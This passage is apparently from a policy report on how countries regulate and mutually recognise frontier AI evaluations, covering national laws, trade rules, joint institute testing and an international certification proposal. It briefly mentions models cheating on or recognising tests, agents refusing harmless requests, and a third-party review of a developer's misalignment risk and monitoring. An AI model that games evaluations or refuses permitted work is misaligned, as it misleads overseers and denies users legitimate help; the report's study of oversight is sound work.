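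Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Some outside scrutiny may come sooner. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

Congress may not pass any of these bills, but the states may have influenced what is in them. Illinois required audits in July, and by December every major federal proposal included independent or government evaluation. The summer's break-ins and the newest models' abilities may also have influenced Congress, and they would have alarmed legislators even if Illinois had not acted.

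### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest to copying the EU's AI Act abroad. Its category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's "high-risk" one. It also requires developers of the most powerful models, defined by a computing threshold, to identify, assess and reduce their systems' risks and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, which gives the ministry someone to contact.

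South Korea's act does not require an outside evaluator, and its penalties are small. A company that ignores an order to comply can be fined at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The EU's maximum of €15 million or more is several hundred times higher. The Korean fine gives OpenAI or Google almost no reason to comply, though they would probably do so to stay on good terms with the government.

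Japan chose a lighter law, its AI promotion act of May 2025. Under it, the government asks companies to cooperate with its policy, and officials can investigate misuse and give advice, but the act has no fines and does not require anyone to evaluate a model. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

Japan's lack of compulsory testing could be called undercutting, but it does little to help a developer escape other countries' rules, which still apply to whatever it sells in those countries. Japan also has its own AI safety institute, so its government evidently sees value in testing but has chosen not to require it. A company might prefer Japan for research it never means to sell, but there is no good evidence that many have moved there for this reason.

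Britain has waited. In July 2024 its new government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not passed any by December 2026. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. The government may have been afraid to act before a much larger partner, but it could also have lost interest and used alignment as an excuse.

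Britain's success with voluntary testing may also help explain why it has not passed a law. Suppose the AI Security Institute's agreements with developers already provide 2 of the 3 units of safety that a law would bring. The law would then add only 1 unit, so even a cost equivalent to 2 units would outweigh the benefit. This holds only while developers keep cooperating.

In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, an Oxford group, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), proposed that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, rather than do everything itself. Britain would keep the power to step in during an emergency, and the law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. To bring in developers of open-weight models, they suggested offering free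 evaluations and safety certificates.

They also answered the fear of losing industry. They expected much of Britain's advantage in AI to come from specialised systems and from using other companies' models. A rule on frontier developers would mostly burden large international firms, and British start-ups could build on the tested models with less to worry about. This argument is persuasive for most British companies, but less so for Google DeepMind, a frontier developer headquartered in London.

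Caputo and colleagues urged Britain to act quickly because few countries had legislated, so a good British law could become the model for others. That argument is weaker now that the EU, South Korea and three American states have laws in force or on the way. Those laws also make it more practical for Britain to rely on foreign regulators, as Caputo and colleagues proposed, although Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028.

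### Copying the text without the protection

A law can spread widely and still protect people poorly. Almada and Radu (2024) warned of this risk in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, which studied a near-final version of the EU's AI Act. They expected other countries to imitate the Act, but thought its spread might undermine the values the EU hoped to promote.

Their argument starts with the limits on the EU's powers. The EU cannot pass a general law merely to protect fundamental rights, but it can harmonise the rules of its single market. Its legislators therefore wrote the AI Act largely as product safety law, which the EU already used for goods such as toys and machinery. The maker must meet certain requirements before selling the product, usually checks its own compliance, and must correct faults that appear later.

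Product safety law measures risk as likelihood times severity. Almada and Radu argue that this suits some harms much better than others. Losses of privacy or dignity are hard to quantify, and many intrusions that each look trivial can add up to a serious harm. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so companies and private standards bodies decide what they mean in practice. A legislature that copies the text will have the same problems.

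A country that copies the Act to protect rights may therefore get less protection than it expects. The EU can rely on its data protection law and charter of fundamental rights as well, but the other country may have no equivalent. Almada and Radu also feared that the gaps in the Act would become harder to fill. When they wrote, the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights that could have filled some of them, but the EU was pressing for a treaty that resembled the Act.

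Their warning applies only partly to tests for dangerous abilities. Helping someone make a pathogen is much closer to the physical harm that product safety law was designed for, even if nobody knows how likely it is. They also counted the Act's duties for models with systemic risk among its provisions that were stricter than the law elsewhere. Harmful manipulation is a harder case because a chatbot could slightly influence millions of people without doing anything to any one person that a tester would call severe.

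The more serious danger for an evaluation rule is that a country copies the duty to test but not the means to check compliance. It could copy Article 55 almost word for word and leave out the European regulator's powers to inspect models and stop sales. Developers would then send that country the same reports they already write for Brussels, and its officials would have no way to tell whether the reports were true.

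## Accepting another country's evaluation: trade agreements and shared test methods

A government that cannot check developers' reports itself could rely on another government's checks. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) already tests leading American models, and Australia could accept its findings instead of paying a second team to repeat the work. Regulators have done this with ordinary goods for decades through mutual recognition, in which countries agree to accept one another's test results or certificates.

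### How recognition works for radio equipment

Most countries require tests of phones, routers and other devices that send radio signals, mainly to stop them interfering with one another. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's testers for this equipment. A manufacturer in Texas can have a router tested at home against European rules and then sell it in Europe. The system works roughly like this:

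1. Each side chooses its own testers. An accreditation body first inspects a laboratory's staff, equipment and records, usually against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories.
2. The laboratory tests the product against the importing side's rules. The agreed methods specify details such as which frequencies to measure and how far the antenna should be from the device.
3. The importing side accepts the certificate as if one of its own testers had issued it.
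4. Either side can challenge a laboratory's competence or suspend its obligations, and regulators keep the power to take a dangerous product off the market.

The two sides did not have to agree on limits, because the laboratories could learn both sets of rules. This is useful for AI, where countries have no common pass mark. A British team could measure a model against an Australian threshold even though Britain has no threshold of its own.

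Building enough trust can take a long time, though. The 1998 agreement also covered inspections of medicine factories, after a planned three-year transition. The US Food and Drug Administration did not finish recognising the inspectors of every EU member state until 2019, and then only for human medicines.

A regulator may also withdraw recognition because of who owns a laboratory. In 2025 the US telecoms regulator barred testers controlled by governments it considers foreign adversaries and began removing several Chinese laboratories from its list of recognized testers. It did not have to show that their test results were wrong. Governments would probably be at least as suspicious of a rival's AI testers.

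An importing country can also accept another country's evaluation without a treaty. Australia's medicines regulator lets a company submit the assessment report of a comparable foreign regulator, such as the American or British one. It aims to decide within 120 working days on the fastest version of this route, compared with 255 for a full application. It still makes its own decision and checks things specific to Australia, such as the label. This one-way arrangement probably suits an importer of AI better than a treaty, since Australia, for example, has no frontier developers who need easier access to Britain.

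### An Australian regulator and a British report

Suppose Australia requires AI models sold there to refuse, with their safeguards on, at least 99% of a fixed set of requests for help with dangerous pathogens. (All figures here are invented.) An American developer wants to sell a new model in Australia. A full evaluation in Canberra would cost A$4 million and take ten weeks, but UK AISI has already tested the model.

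The Australian regulator recognised UK AISI a year earlier, after examining its staff, methods and funding, and whether it could report findings that a developer disliked. The developer now lets UK AISI send the regulator its full report in confidence. The report gives a refusal rate of 99.6% in English. The regulator compares that figure with its own threshold, because UK AISI does not approve or reject models.

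The officials still have some work to do:

- They confirm that Australians will get the version the British tested, with the same safeguards. A later update might need a new test.
- They translate a sample of the requests into Mandarin, Arabic and Vietnamese, which many Australians speak at home. The refusal rate in Vietnamese is only 96%, so the developer has to improve its filter.
- They look for local uses that the British did not consider. An Australian company plans to build the model into a telehealth service, so they check how it responds to a suicidal patient and whether it gives the number of an Australian crisis line.

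Reviewing the report costs A$300,000, and the local tests cost A$400,000. The regulator approves the repaired model after four weeks, saving A$3.3 million and six weeks.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for testing models in local languages. Government bodies from Singapore, Australia, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and other harms. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, though results in every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

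Vij and colleagues also found that prompts need to be adapted to each culture, not just translated literally. Native speakers can therefore contribute cultural knowledge that a foreign institute may lack. The two models tested are old and fairly small, so the gap may be different for current ones. Testing a sample in three languages would take little effort and show whether it is.

The A$3.3 million saving is small compared with the harm that a missed danger could do. A full repeat of the evaluation would pay for itself if it had more than about a 1 in 300 chance of catching a danger the British had missed and preventing a A$1 billion loss to Australia. But a second team using the same methods would probably miss the same things, so the regulator would do better to spend part of the saving on a test the British had not run.

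### World Trade Organization rules

An evaluation rule restricts trade, so a foreign government could challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO has separate agreements for goods and services, and which one covers an AI model depends on how the model is supplied. A hosted model is most naturally a service, because customers pay to use a computer system that stays abroad. A robot with a model built into it is a good. A downloaded model is harder to classify. WTO members have disagreed about how to treat downloaded software since at least 1998, when they began a work programme on electronic commerce.

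The classification matters because the rules on testing are much more detailed for goods. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country can regulate products to protect human safety or national security, but may not restrict trade more than necessary. It must base its rules on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. It must also accept foreign test results "whenever possible", even if the methods differ from its own, provided it is satisfied that they give equivalent assurance. A regulator that doubts a foreign test can therefore reject the results, but should be able to explain why.

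For services, much depends on what each country has promised, and many have promised to open their markets to foreign computer services. The most relevant dispute began when Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a complete ban on supplying a service online amounted to a quota of zero, which broke an American commitment to open that market. The United States could in principle defend its laws as protecting public morals, but it lost on this point because it had not shown that it treated foreign and American companies alike when they took remote bets on horse races.

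An evaluation rule is easier to defend than a ban, because a developer that passes the test can sell its model. The rule would probably count as regulation of a service's quality. Such regulation should rest on objective and transparent criteria and be no more burdensome than necessary. But a test that no existing model could pass might look like a ban in disguise. The condition that Good Ancestors proposed for New South Wales in 2023 would have been vulnerable to that complaint, and a rule that exempted Australian developers would be too.

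Countries can recognise foreign certificates for services too, by treaty or on their own. If Australia accepted British evaluation reports, it would have to give Singapore a fair chance to show that its institute was equally good, and China could ask for the same chance. Australia could turn down an institute that was incompetent or lacked independence, but a refusal based only on nationality would be much harder to justify under ordinary trade rules. The text on recognising service certificates mainly concerns the people and firms that supply services, such as accountants, and nobody has tested how it applies to AI models.

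Both agreements allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as the country does not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse for protectionism. A test of whether an AI model will help users with pathogens fits this exception well, and better than a test of whether it will help with fraud. The services agreement also has an exception for enforcing laws against deceptive practices, which is relevant to fraud.

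The exception for national security covers only matters such as military supplies and nuclear materials, and action taken during war or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute over Russian restrictions on goods in transit, a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. A country that wants to test models in peacetime would be safer relying on the exception for protecting life and health.

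The requirement that a measure be necessary also gives regulators a reason to accept foreign reports. If Australia insisted on repeating a sound British test, a complainant could argue that accepting the British report would protect Australians just as well with less disruption to trade. Australia would have a stronger defence if it could show that the British test left something out.

Even a successful complaint may have little direct effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Australia and the EU have joined a substitute appeals system, but the United States has not. For an Australian rule that affects American companies, direct pressure from the US government is a bigger risk than a WTO ruling.

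### Demands for source code

Some evaluators want to see how a model works as well as how it behaves, but newer trade agreements restrict what governments can demand. Negotiators added these restrictions because companies feared that states would require them to hand over valuable software to enter a market.

The CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, has had such a clause since 2018. A member may not require access to source code (the instructions programmers write) owned by another member's companies as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. The clause covers only mass-market software, not software for critical infrastructure. It has no specific exception for regulators, but they can order changes to code to make it comply with the law, and the agreement's general exceptions for life and health apply.

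The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, goes further in one respect by also protecting algorithms expressed in source code. It defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps to solve a problem or obtain a result, which covers almost anything a program does. But it lets a regulator demand code or algorithms for purposes including "a specific investigation, inspection, examination", if the regulator protects them from unauthorised disclosure.

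Whether an evaluation rule is compatible with these clauses depends on what it requires the developer to provide:

| What the evaluator needs | How the clauses probably apply |
|---|---|
| Answers to test prompts | They don't, because the developer hands over no code |
| Use of the model with its safeguards switched off | They don't, if the model stays on the developer's servers |
| A copy of the model's parameters | Unclear, because training produces these numbers and no programmer writes them |
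| Code for training the model or filtering its answers | They do, so the regulator needs an exception |

Most tests for dangerous abilities need only the kinds of access in the first two rows. A legislature could require this access by default and ask for code only when an investigator has a particular reason to see it. A rule that every developer must hand over its code before every sale would be harder to defend, because it is difficult to describe that as a specific inspection.

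The clauses also protect only companies from countries that have signed the relevant agreement. The United States is not in the CPTPP, and its 2005 free trade agreement with Australia has no source-code clause, so neither agreement would prevent Australia from asking OpenAI for code. The CPTPP might protect the Canadian developer Cohere from the same request. Mexico would have to respect the source-code clause in the newer North American agreement when dealing with OpenAI.

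In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting a source-code clause in WTO negotiations on electronic commerce, saying it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology. The text that most of the negotiating governments settled on in July 2024 has no such clause. On the whole, source-code clauses are a reason to draft an evaluation rule carefully, but not a serious obstacle to having one.

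### Do two institutes get the same result?

Trade law lets an importing country refuse a foreign test that is not as good as its own, but someone has to judge whether the foreign test is as good. Governments began comparing their tests of AI models in 2024.

In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, both only a few months old, signed a memorandum of understanding. According to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*, they agreed to develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how they later tested that model before its release in October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests". They shared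 their results, but neither institute had the power to approve the model, so there was no approval for the other to recognise.

A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

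The network's new name leaves out safety, and its members do not all share the same aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) listed the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The British announcement emphasised public trust and rigorous measurement. These differences need not prevent institutes from agreeing on how to run a test, but could make it harder to agree on which results should stop a sale.

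For its first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They chose public tests of harmless abilities because they wanted to compare methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gave these scores, in percent:

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
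|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, the teams shared their code and records to find out why the first results differed. They traced the difference to how their software extracted the model's answers and how long they let those answers run. After Singapore's score was updated, the gap between the highest and lowest results shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6.

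In reading comprehension, all three teams tested the same model but deliberately gave it different instructions. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two used basic ones. The American score was more than nine points higher than the British score, although no team had made a mistake.

Now suppose that the reading test had measured a dangerous ability, and that a model scoring 80 or more could not be sold. The American report would block the sale, and the other two would allow it. A tester who makes less effort to find a dangerous ability gets a more reassuring result. If Australia accepted reports from all three institutes, a developer would have a reason to choose the least thorough one. The regulator could prevent this by specifying the method or by asking for every existing report on the model.

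### Testing agents

Tests of AI agents, which use tools and take many steps on their own, are harder to compare. Members of the network tested agents in their third joint exercise and published the results in July 2025. The exercise used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, such as programs for reading files or sending money. Nine governments and institutions took part, and Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

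UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reported that the agents passed about 40% of these tasks in English. In their best languages, one model passed about 57% and the other about 35%. The highest pass rates in the earlier exercise, which mostly tested conversations, were about 99%. The drop suggests that agents may be less safe than chatbots, although the models and topics also changed.

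An agent can fail a safety test without doing harm. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request, and sometimes if it could not operate the tools. A regulator in another country who saw only a low overall pass rate could mistake an incompetent agent for a dangerous one.

Grading was unreliable too. The institutes used two AI models to judge the agents' behaviour, and these disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages the models were more lenient than the humans. If an institute relied on them without human checks, its report could make an agent look safer than it was.

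UK AISI led the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office as the three members that ran them. The testers began with identical settings, then varied them one at a time. Increasing the randomness of the answers made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text each agent could use produced almost no extra successes.

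UK AISI also found that the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. More capable agents could probably have worked around these faults, but the faults may have made the tested agents look less able to hack than they were. An importing regulator should therefore ask for the records of failed attempts, because a summary that reports only a low success rate would not reveal such faults.

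### What the shared guidance leaves out

By early 2026 the network's members had agreed on some basic principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed several that would help a regulator reading another country's report: testers should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The members had not settled how much testers should disclose or how closely their reports should follow a fixed template.

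Disclosure is especially difficult for the most serious dangers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency, with exceptions for sensitive material such as test questions about weapons or hacking. Publishing such questions could help attackers, and developers might train models on them. An importing state would need either a secure way to see the questions or enough trust in a foreign institute to accept its judgement on the most important tests.

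The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. *Best Practice* advises testers to record the exact model version, the settings and whether the safeguards were on. Testers should use one set of questions to improve their instructions and a separate set for the final score. They should also look for signs that the model cheated or recognised that it was being tested.

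To make results comparable, the guidance recommends that testers always score answers in the same way. It is more flexible about prompts, because different models may need different ones to show their full ability. This is sensible, but it allows the kind of difference that separated the American and British reading scores. A regulator would still have to judge whether a foreign team had tried hard enough to bring out a model's full ability.

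The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers only automated evaluations that use existing tests. It does not cover agents, adversarial attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people do something, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or the interpretation of results. An evaluation rule aimed at preventing catastrophes would depend heavily on these missing parts. For example, to find out whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, testers may need to compare people who use the model with people who have only internet search.

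The network does not set pass marks and cannot bind its members. It also does not certify testers, so a country that wants to recognise a foreign institute has to assess it without the kind of accreditation that radio laboratories have. The members plan to issue guidance on agents next, which would fill one of the larger gaps.

The guidance may also carry limited weight in trade law. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a standard counts as international only if the organization that set it is open to the relevant institutions of every WTO member. A network of ten probably does not qualify. Australia could therefore depart from the guidance without having to justify this at the WTO, but following the guidance would not give it the legal protection that comes with following an international standard. To get that protection, governments would have to take the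 same methods to an open body such as the International Organization for Standardization.

### When a recognised test is weak

Even if two institutes use identical methods, the quality of their results is limited by the testers' access to the model and their freedom to report what they find. If a test is weak, every country that recognises it will miss the same problems.

A short verdict can leave out much about how a review was done, as METR's work on Anthropic shows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing,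 and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

METR's best guess in that October review was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

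If an Australian official received a certificate stating only that an independent evaluator agreed the risk was low, the official might rely on it to approve Anthropic's next, more capable model. The statement would be true, but METR's main reason for reassurance might no longer apply to the new model. An importing state needs the evaluator's reasons as well as the conclusion, and should treat a certificate as expired once those reasons no longer hold.

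A month before the review, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had called for stronger terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) responded to company leaders who had said they wanted outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, wanted the evaluators to have access equal to that of highly privileged employees. They also wanted companies to:

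- use several organisations that they do not own, govern or pay according to the findings;
- let evaluators publish their methods, findings and disagreements, with only limited and temporary redactions;
- protect evaluators from lawsuits or loss of funding when the findings are unflattering.

The October review did not meet these conditions, since METR saw only one internal document and Anthropic could have blocked publication. The review should not be dismissed for that, because METR disclosed the terms, published sharp criticism and expected different terms in future. A regulator could use the letter as a checklist for deciding which foreign reports to recognise, and give a review like this one less weight than a full investigation.

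Better access solves only part of the problem for an importing state. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described a separate study, with much greater access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

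The letter's signatories accepted some redactions to protect intellectual property, so evaluators could meet all the signatories' conditions and still publish a report that outsiders cannot check. An importing state could refuse to recognize an evaluation unless it receives the unredacted report. A developer would probably rather show its secrets to one regulator than publish them, though it may worry that a small agency cannot protect them from spies. If the developer refuses, the state can run its own tests or ask a trusted foreign institute to check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

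Recognition could also make foreign institutes' work harder. UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation. If Australia began refusing models because of UK AISI's reports, a developer might give the institute less access or insist that it keep its findings confidential. Britain could prevent this by making access compulsory, but then the Australian rule would depend on a law that only the British Parliament can pass.

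## Making access to markets and models conditional on another country's rules

One country cannot make another pass a law, but a group of countries could refuse to trade in AI with any country that lacks an adequate one. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this, called jurisdictional certification. An international body would certify each country's oversight of AI, and the body's members would restrict trade with countries that fail.

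### How certification would work

The proposal covers only civilian AI, because companies build most frontier models and agreements on military uses would probably take longer. It has five steps:

1. A group of states creates an International AI Organization (IAIO), which writes minimum standards with the help of national regulators and companies.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. In the authors' example, a state would license large models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The developer or a third party would evaluate each model.
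3. The IAIO audits the state. It checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it.
4. The IAIO certifies the state or refuses to.
5. Members bar imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting AI chips and models to those states.

The IAIO audits states instead of companies mainly to protect secrets. The United States would not want foreign inspectors, possibly including Chinese ones, to learn how OpenAI trains its models. If American officials inspect OpenAI, the IAIO only has to judge those officials, but it may not notice if they are lenient.

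Certification would not necessarily spread independent evaluation, because the authors' example lets developers test their own models. Members that wanted independent testers would have to write that requirement into the standards. The authors also suggested licensing models trained with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the US FRONTIER Act. They expected to adjust their threshold as training methods improved.

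In the basic form of the scheme, the IAIO asks members to restrict trade, but each decides for itself whether to comply. A member could keep buying cheap AI from an uncertified state. If enough members did so, uncertified states would lose almost nothing by staying outside the scheme.

In the stronger form, a state must put the trade restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it. Suppose Japan were a member and kept importing from an uncertified state. Japan would lose its certificate, and the other members would have to restrict trade with Japan too. Because their laws would already require this, governments would have to organise themselves to avoid punishing a rule-breaker, the reverse of the usual situation. This could persuade a government to join even if it would rather benefit from other countries' safety rules without adopting its own.

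Trager and colleagues treat the stronger form as an option. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, includes the import ban among the standards from the start and says that only "a few major players" might found the regime.

The paper concedes that the stronger form would be harder to launch and could unravel. If one very large market left, the remaining members would have to stop trading with it or drop the requirement, and many would drop it. The punishment is also not fully automatic, because the IAIO still has to decide that Japan has failed, and Japan's allies may sit on its board.

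### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal on three existing systems. In each, an international body without a police force of its own judges how well states regulate an industry.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but its standards have force because countries whose airspace is valuable to airlines use them. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, rates foreign regulators against ICAO standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its regulator fails to meet them. China and the EU have related rules.

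After an ICAO audit found a serious weakness in how Thailand licensed airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights in 2015, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand did not regain the top American rating until April 2025.

On safety, Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding treaty, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times more passengers. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts also contributed to this improvement. ICAO began compulsory safety audits only in 1999, so the audits cannot explain most of the decline.

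In shipping, the International Maritime Organization, another UN agency, audits states, but port officials enforce the rules on ships. They board ships and can detain unsafe ones. A 2008 study by Pierre Cariou and two colleagues, using Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001, found that after one inspection, ships had about 63% fewer faults at the next.

That is good evidence for inspecting ships, but not much evidence for or against auditing states. The AI equivalent of inspecting a ship would be an importing country testing the model itself, so shipping supports an ordinary evaluation rule at least as well as it supports certification. Shipping also has a loophole that AI could share, which is that an owner can register a ship in Panama or Liberia without living there. A frontier developer would find it harder to move its staff and data centres, but moving its legal headquarters might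 be easy.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, is probably the closest model. It has 40 recommendations on stopping money laundering and terrorist financing, and it judges whether each country's system achieves 11 practical outcomes. It puts countries with weak systems on a public "grey" or "black" list. FATF urges its members to take countermeasures against the worst black-listed countries. It does not ask for sanctions against grey-listed countries, but foreign banks often check customers from those countries more closely or stop dealing with them.

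Grey-listing appears to be expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. An earlier study of bank payments, by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, found a milder effect. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before.

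These studies measured different things, so their figures do not conflict. However, FATF may list a country when its government is already in trouble, and investors might have left anyway. It is fairly safe to conclude that listing hurts a country, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

More governments now formally comply with the FATF's recommendations. According to FATF figures that Trager and colleagues cite, 76% of countries complied in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012. But they acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. An AI body could have the same problem if states passed the required laws but tested models badly.

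Trager and colleagues also rely on a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which covered 224 studies of international treaties. Treaties on trade and finance usually achieved their aims, while most others did not, but this does not show that adding a trade ban to a safety agreement would make it work as well as a trade agreement. The review supports adding a ban more directly by finding that enforcement was the only design feature that seemed capable of making other kinds of treaty more effective.

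### Tracing AI through a supply chain

A country can inspect aircraft when they land and ships when they dock, but AI can contribute to a product without leaving any sign of it. The proposed import standard would apply to any AI "involved in product development". A car might contain software that an engineer wrote with help from an uncertified model, and a customs officer couldn't tell by looking at the car.

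The importer would have to rely on suppliers' declarations. Suppose a car has parts from 200 suppliers and each has a 99% chance of declaring its AI use correctly. The chance that all 200 declarations are correct is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Most of the mistakes would probably be innocent, since suppliers may not know which model is inside the tools they buy.

The paper compares this problem to timber. Certifiers follow wood from the forest to the shop because nobody can identify sustainable wood by sight. For digital files, the paper points to techniques that record who made a file and whether anyone has altered it. These techniques help only if the people who handle the file keep the record, and someone evading an import ban would delete it. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and that control systems would have to develop further.

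R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That seems too strong for hosted models, because a developer controls its own servers and can cut off customers within hours. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models and for finished goods that AI helped to design.

Members could therefore start with a narrower ban covering direct sales of hosted models and products that send requests to them. This ban would be much easier to enforce, but it would leave out many of the goods in the original proposal.

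### Trade law and poorer countries

Trager and colleagues think the restrictions could survive a complaint at the World Trade Organization, whose rules allow measures necessary to protect life and health. A panel would consider how important the aim is, how much the restrictions contribute to it, how much they limit trade, and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues are confident that preventing catastrophes is an important aim, but accept that whether the restrictions would be effective and what alternatives exist depend on the details.

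The main difficulty with banning models from uncertified states is that members could take the milder step of testing each model. A ban would keep out a careful developer's model because of its home government's failings, even if independent testers had found the model safe. That government could object that members should test the model instead. Members would then need to show that testing is not enough, for example because they also need to know how the company secures its models during development.

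Another hope for the IAIO is that its standards would count as international standards, which have special protection under trade law. Standards set by a club of a few major players probably wouldn't qualify, because the club would be too exclusive.

Poorer states might struggle to pay for a regulator, so the IAIO would offer to monitor companies there directly and leave punishment to the state. There is a precedent in aviation, where a 2016 ICAO audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States then helped train local officials, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

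But a poor country with no frontier developers may have few companies to monitor and could lose more from the import ban. If China stayed outside, a Kenyan start-up that relied on a cheap Chinese open-weight model would have to replace it or lose customers in member countries. Under the proposal, the IAIO or another body would also help to share safe AI technology, which could reduce these losses if members paid for it.

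### If a host state stays outside

The proposal is weakest if the United States does not join, because members would then have to ban most of the world's best models. That would hurt the members as well as American developers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that members' customers get a net benefit of $80 billion a year from American models, after subtracting what they pay, and would get $60 billion from the best certified alternatives. A ban would then cost those customers $20 billion a year. If American developers make $20 billion a year in profit from these sales, both sides lose the same amount. If the alternatives improve until they provide a net benefit of $75 billion, the ban costs members only $5 billion, and their threat to impose it becomes much more believable. The strength of the threat therefore depends on the quality of the alternatives as well as the size of the members'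 market.

Trager and colleagues suggest two ways to encourage countries that host AI companies to join the International AI Organization (IAIO). The most advanced AI countries could get reserved seats on its board, as the most advanced nuclear countries do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each country's own officials would also inspect its companies, so foreigners would learn less about them. If the founders could not persuade every country to join, they could start with a small group and expand.

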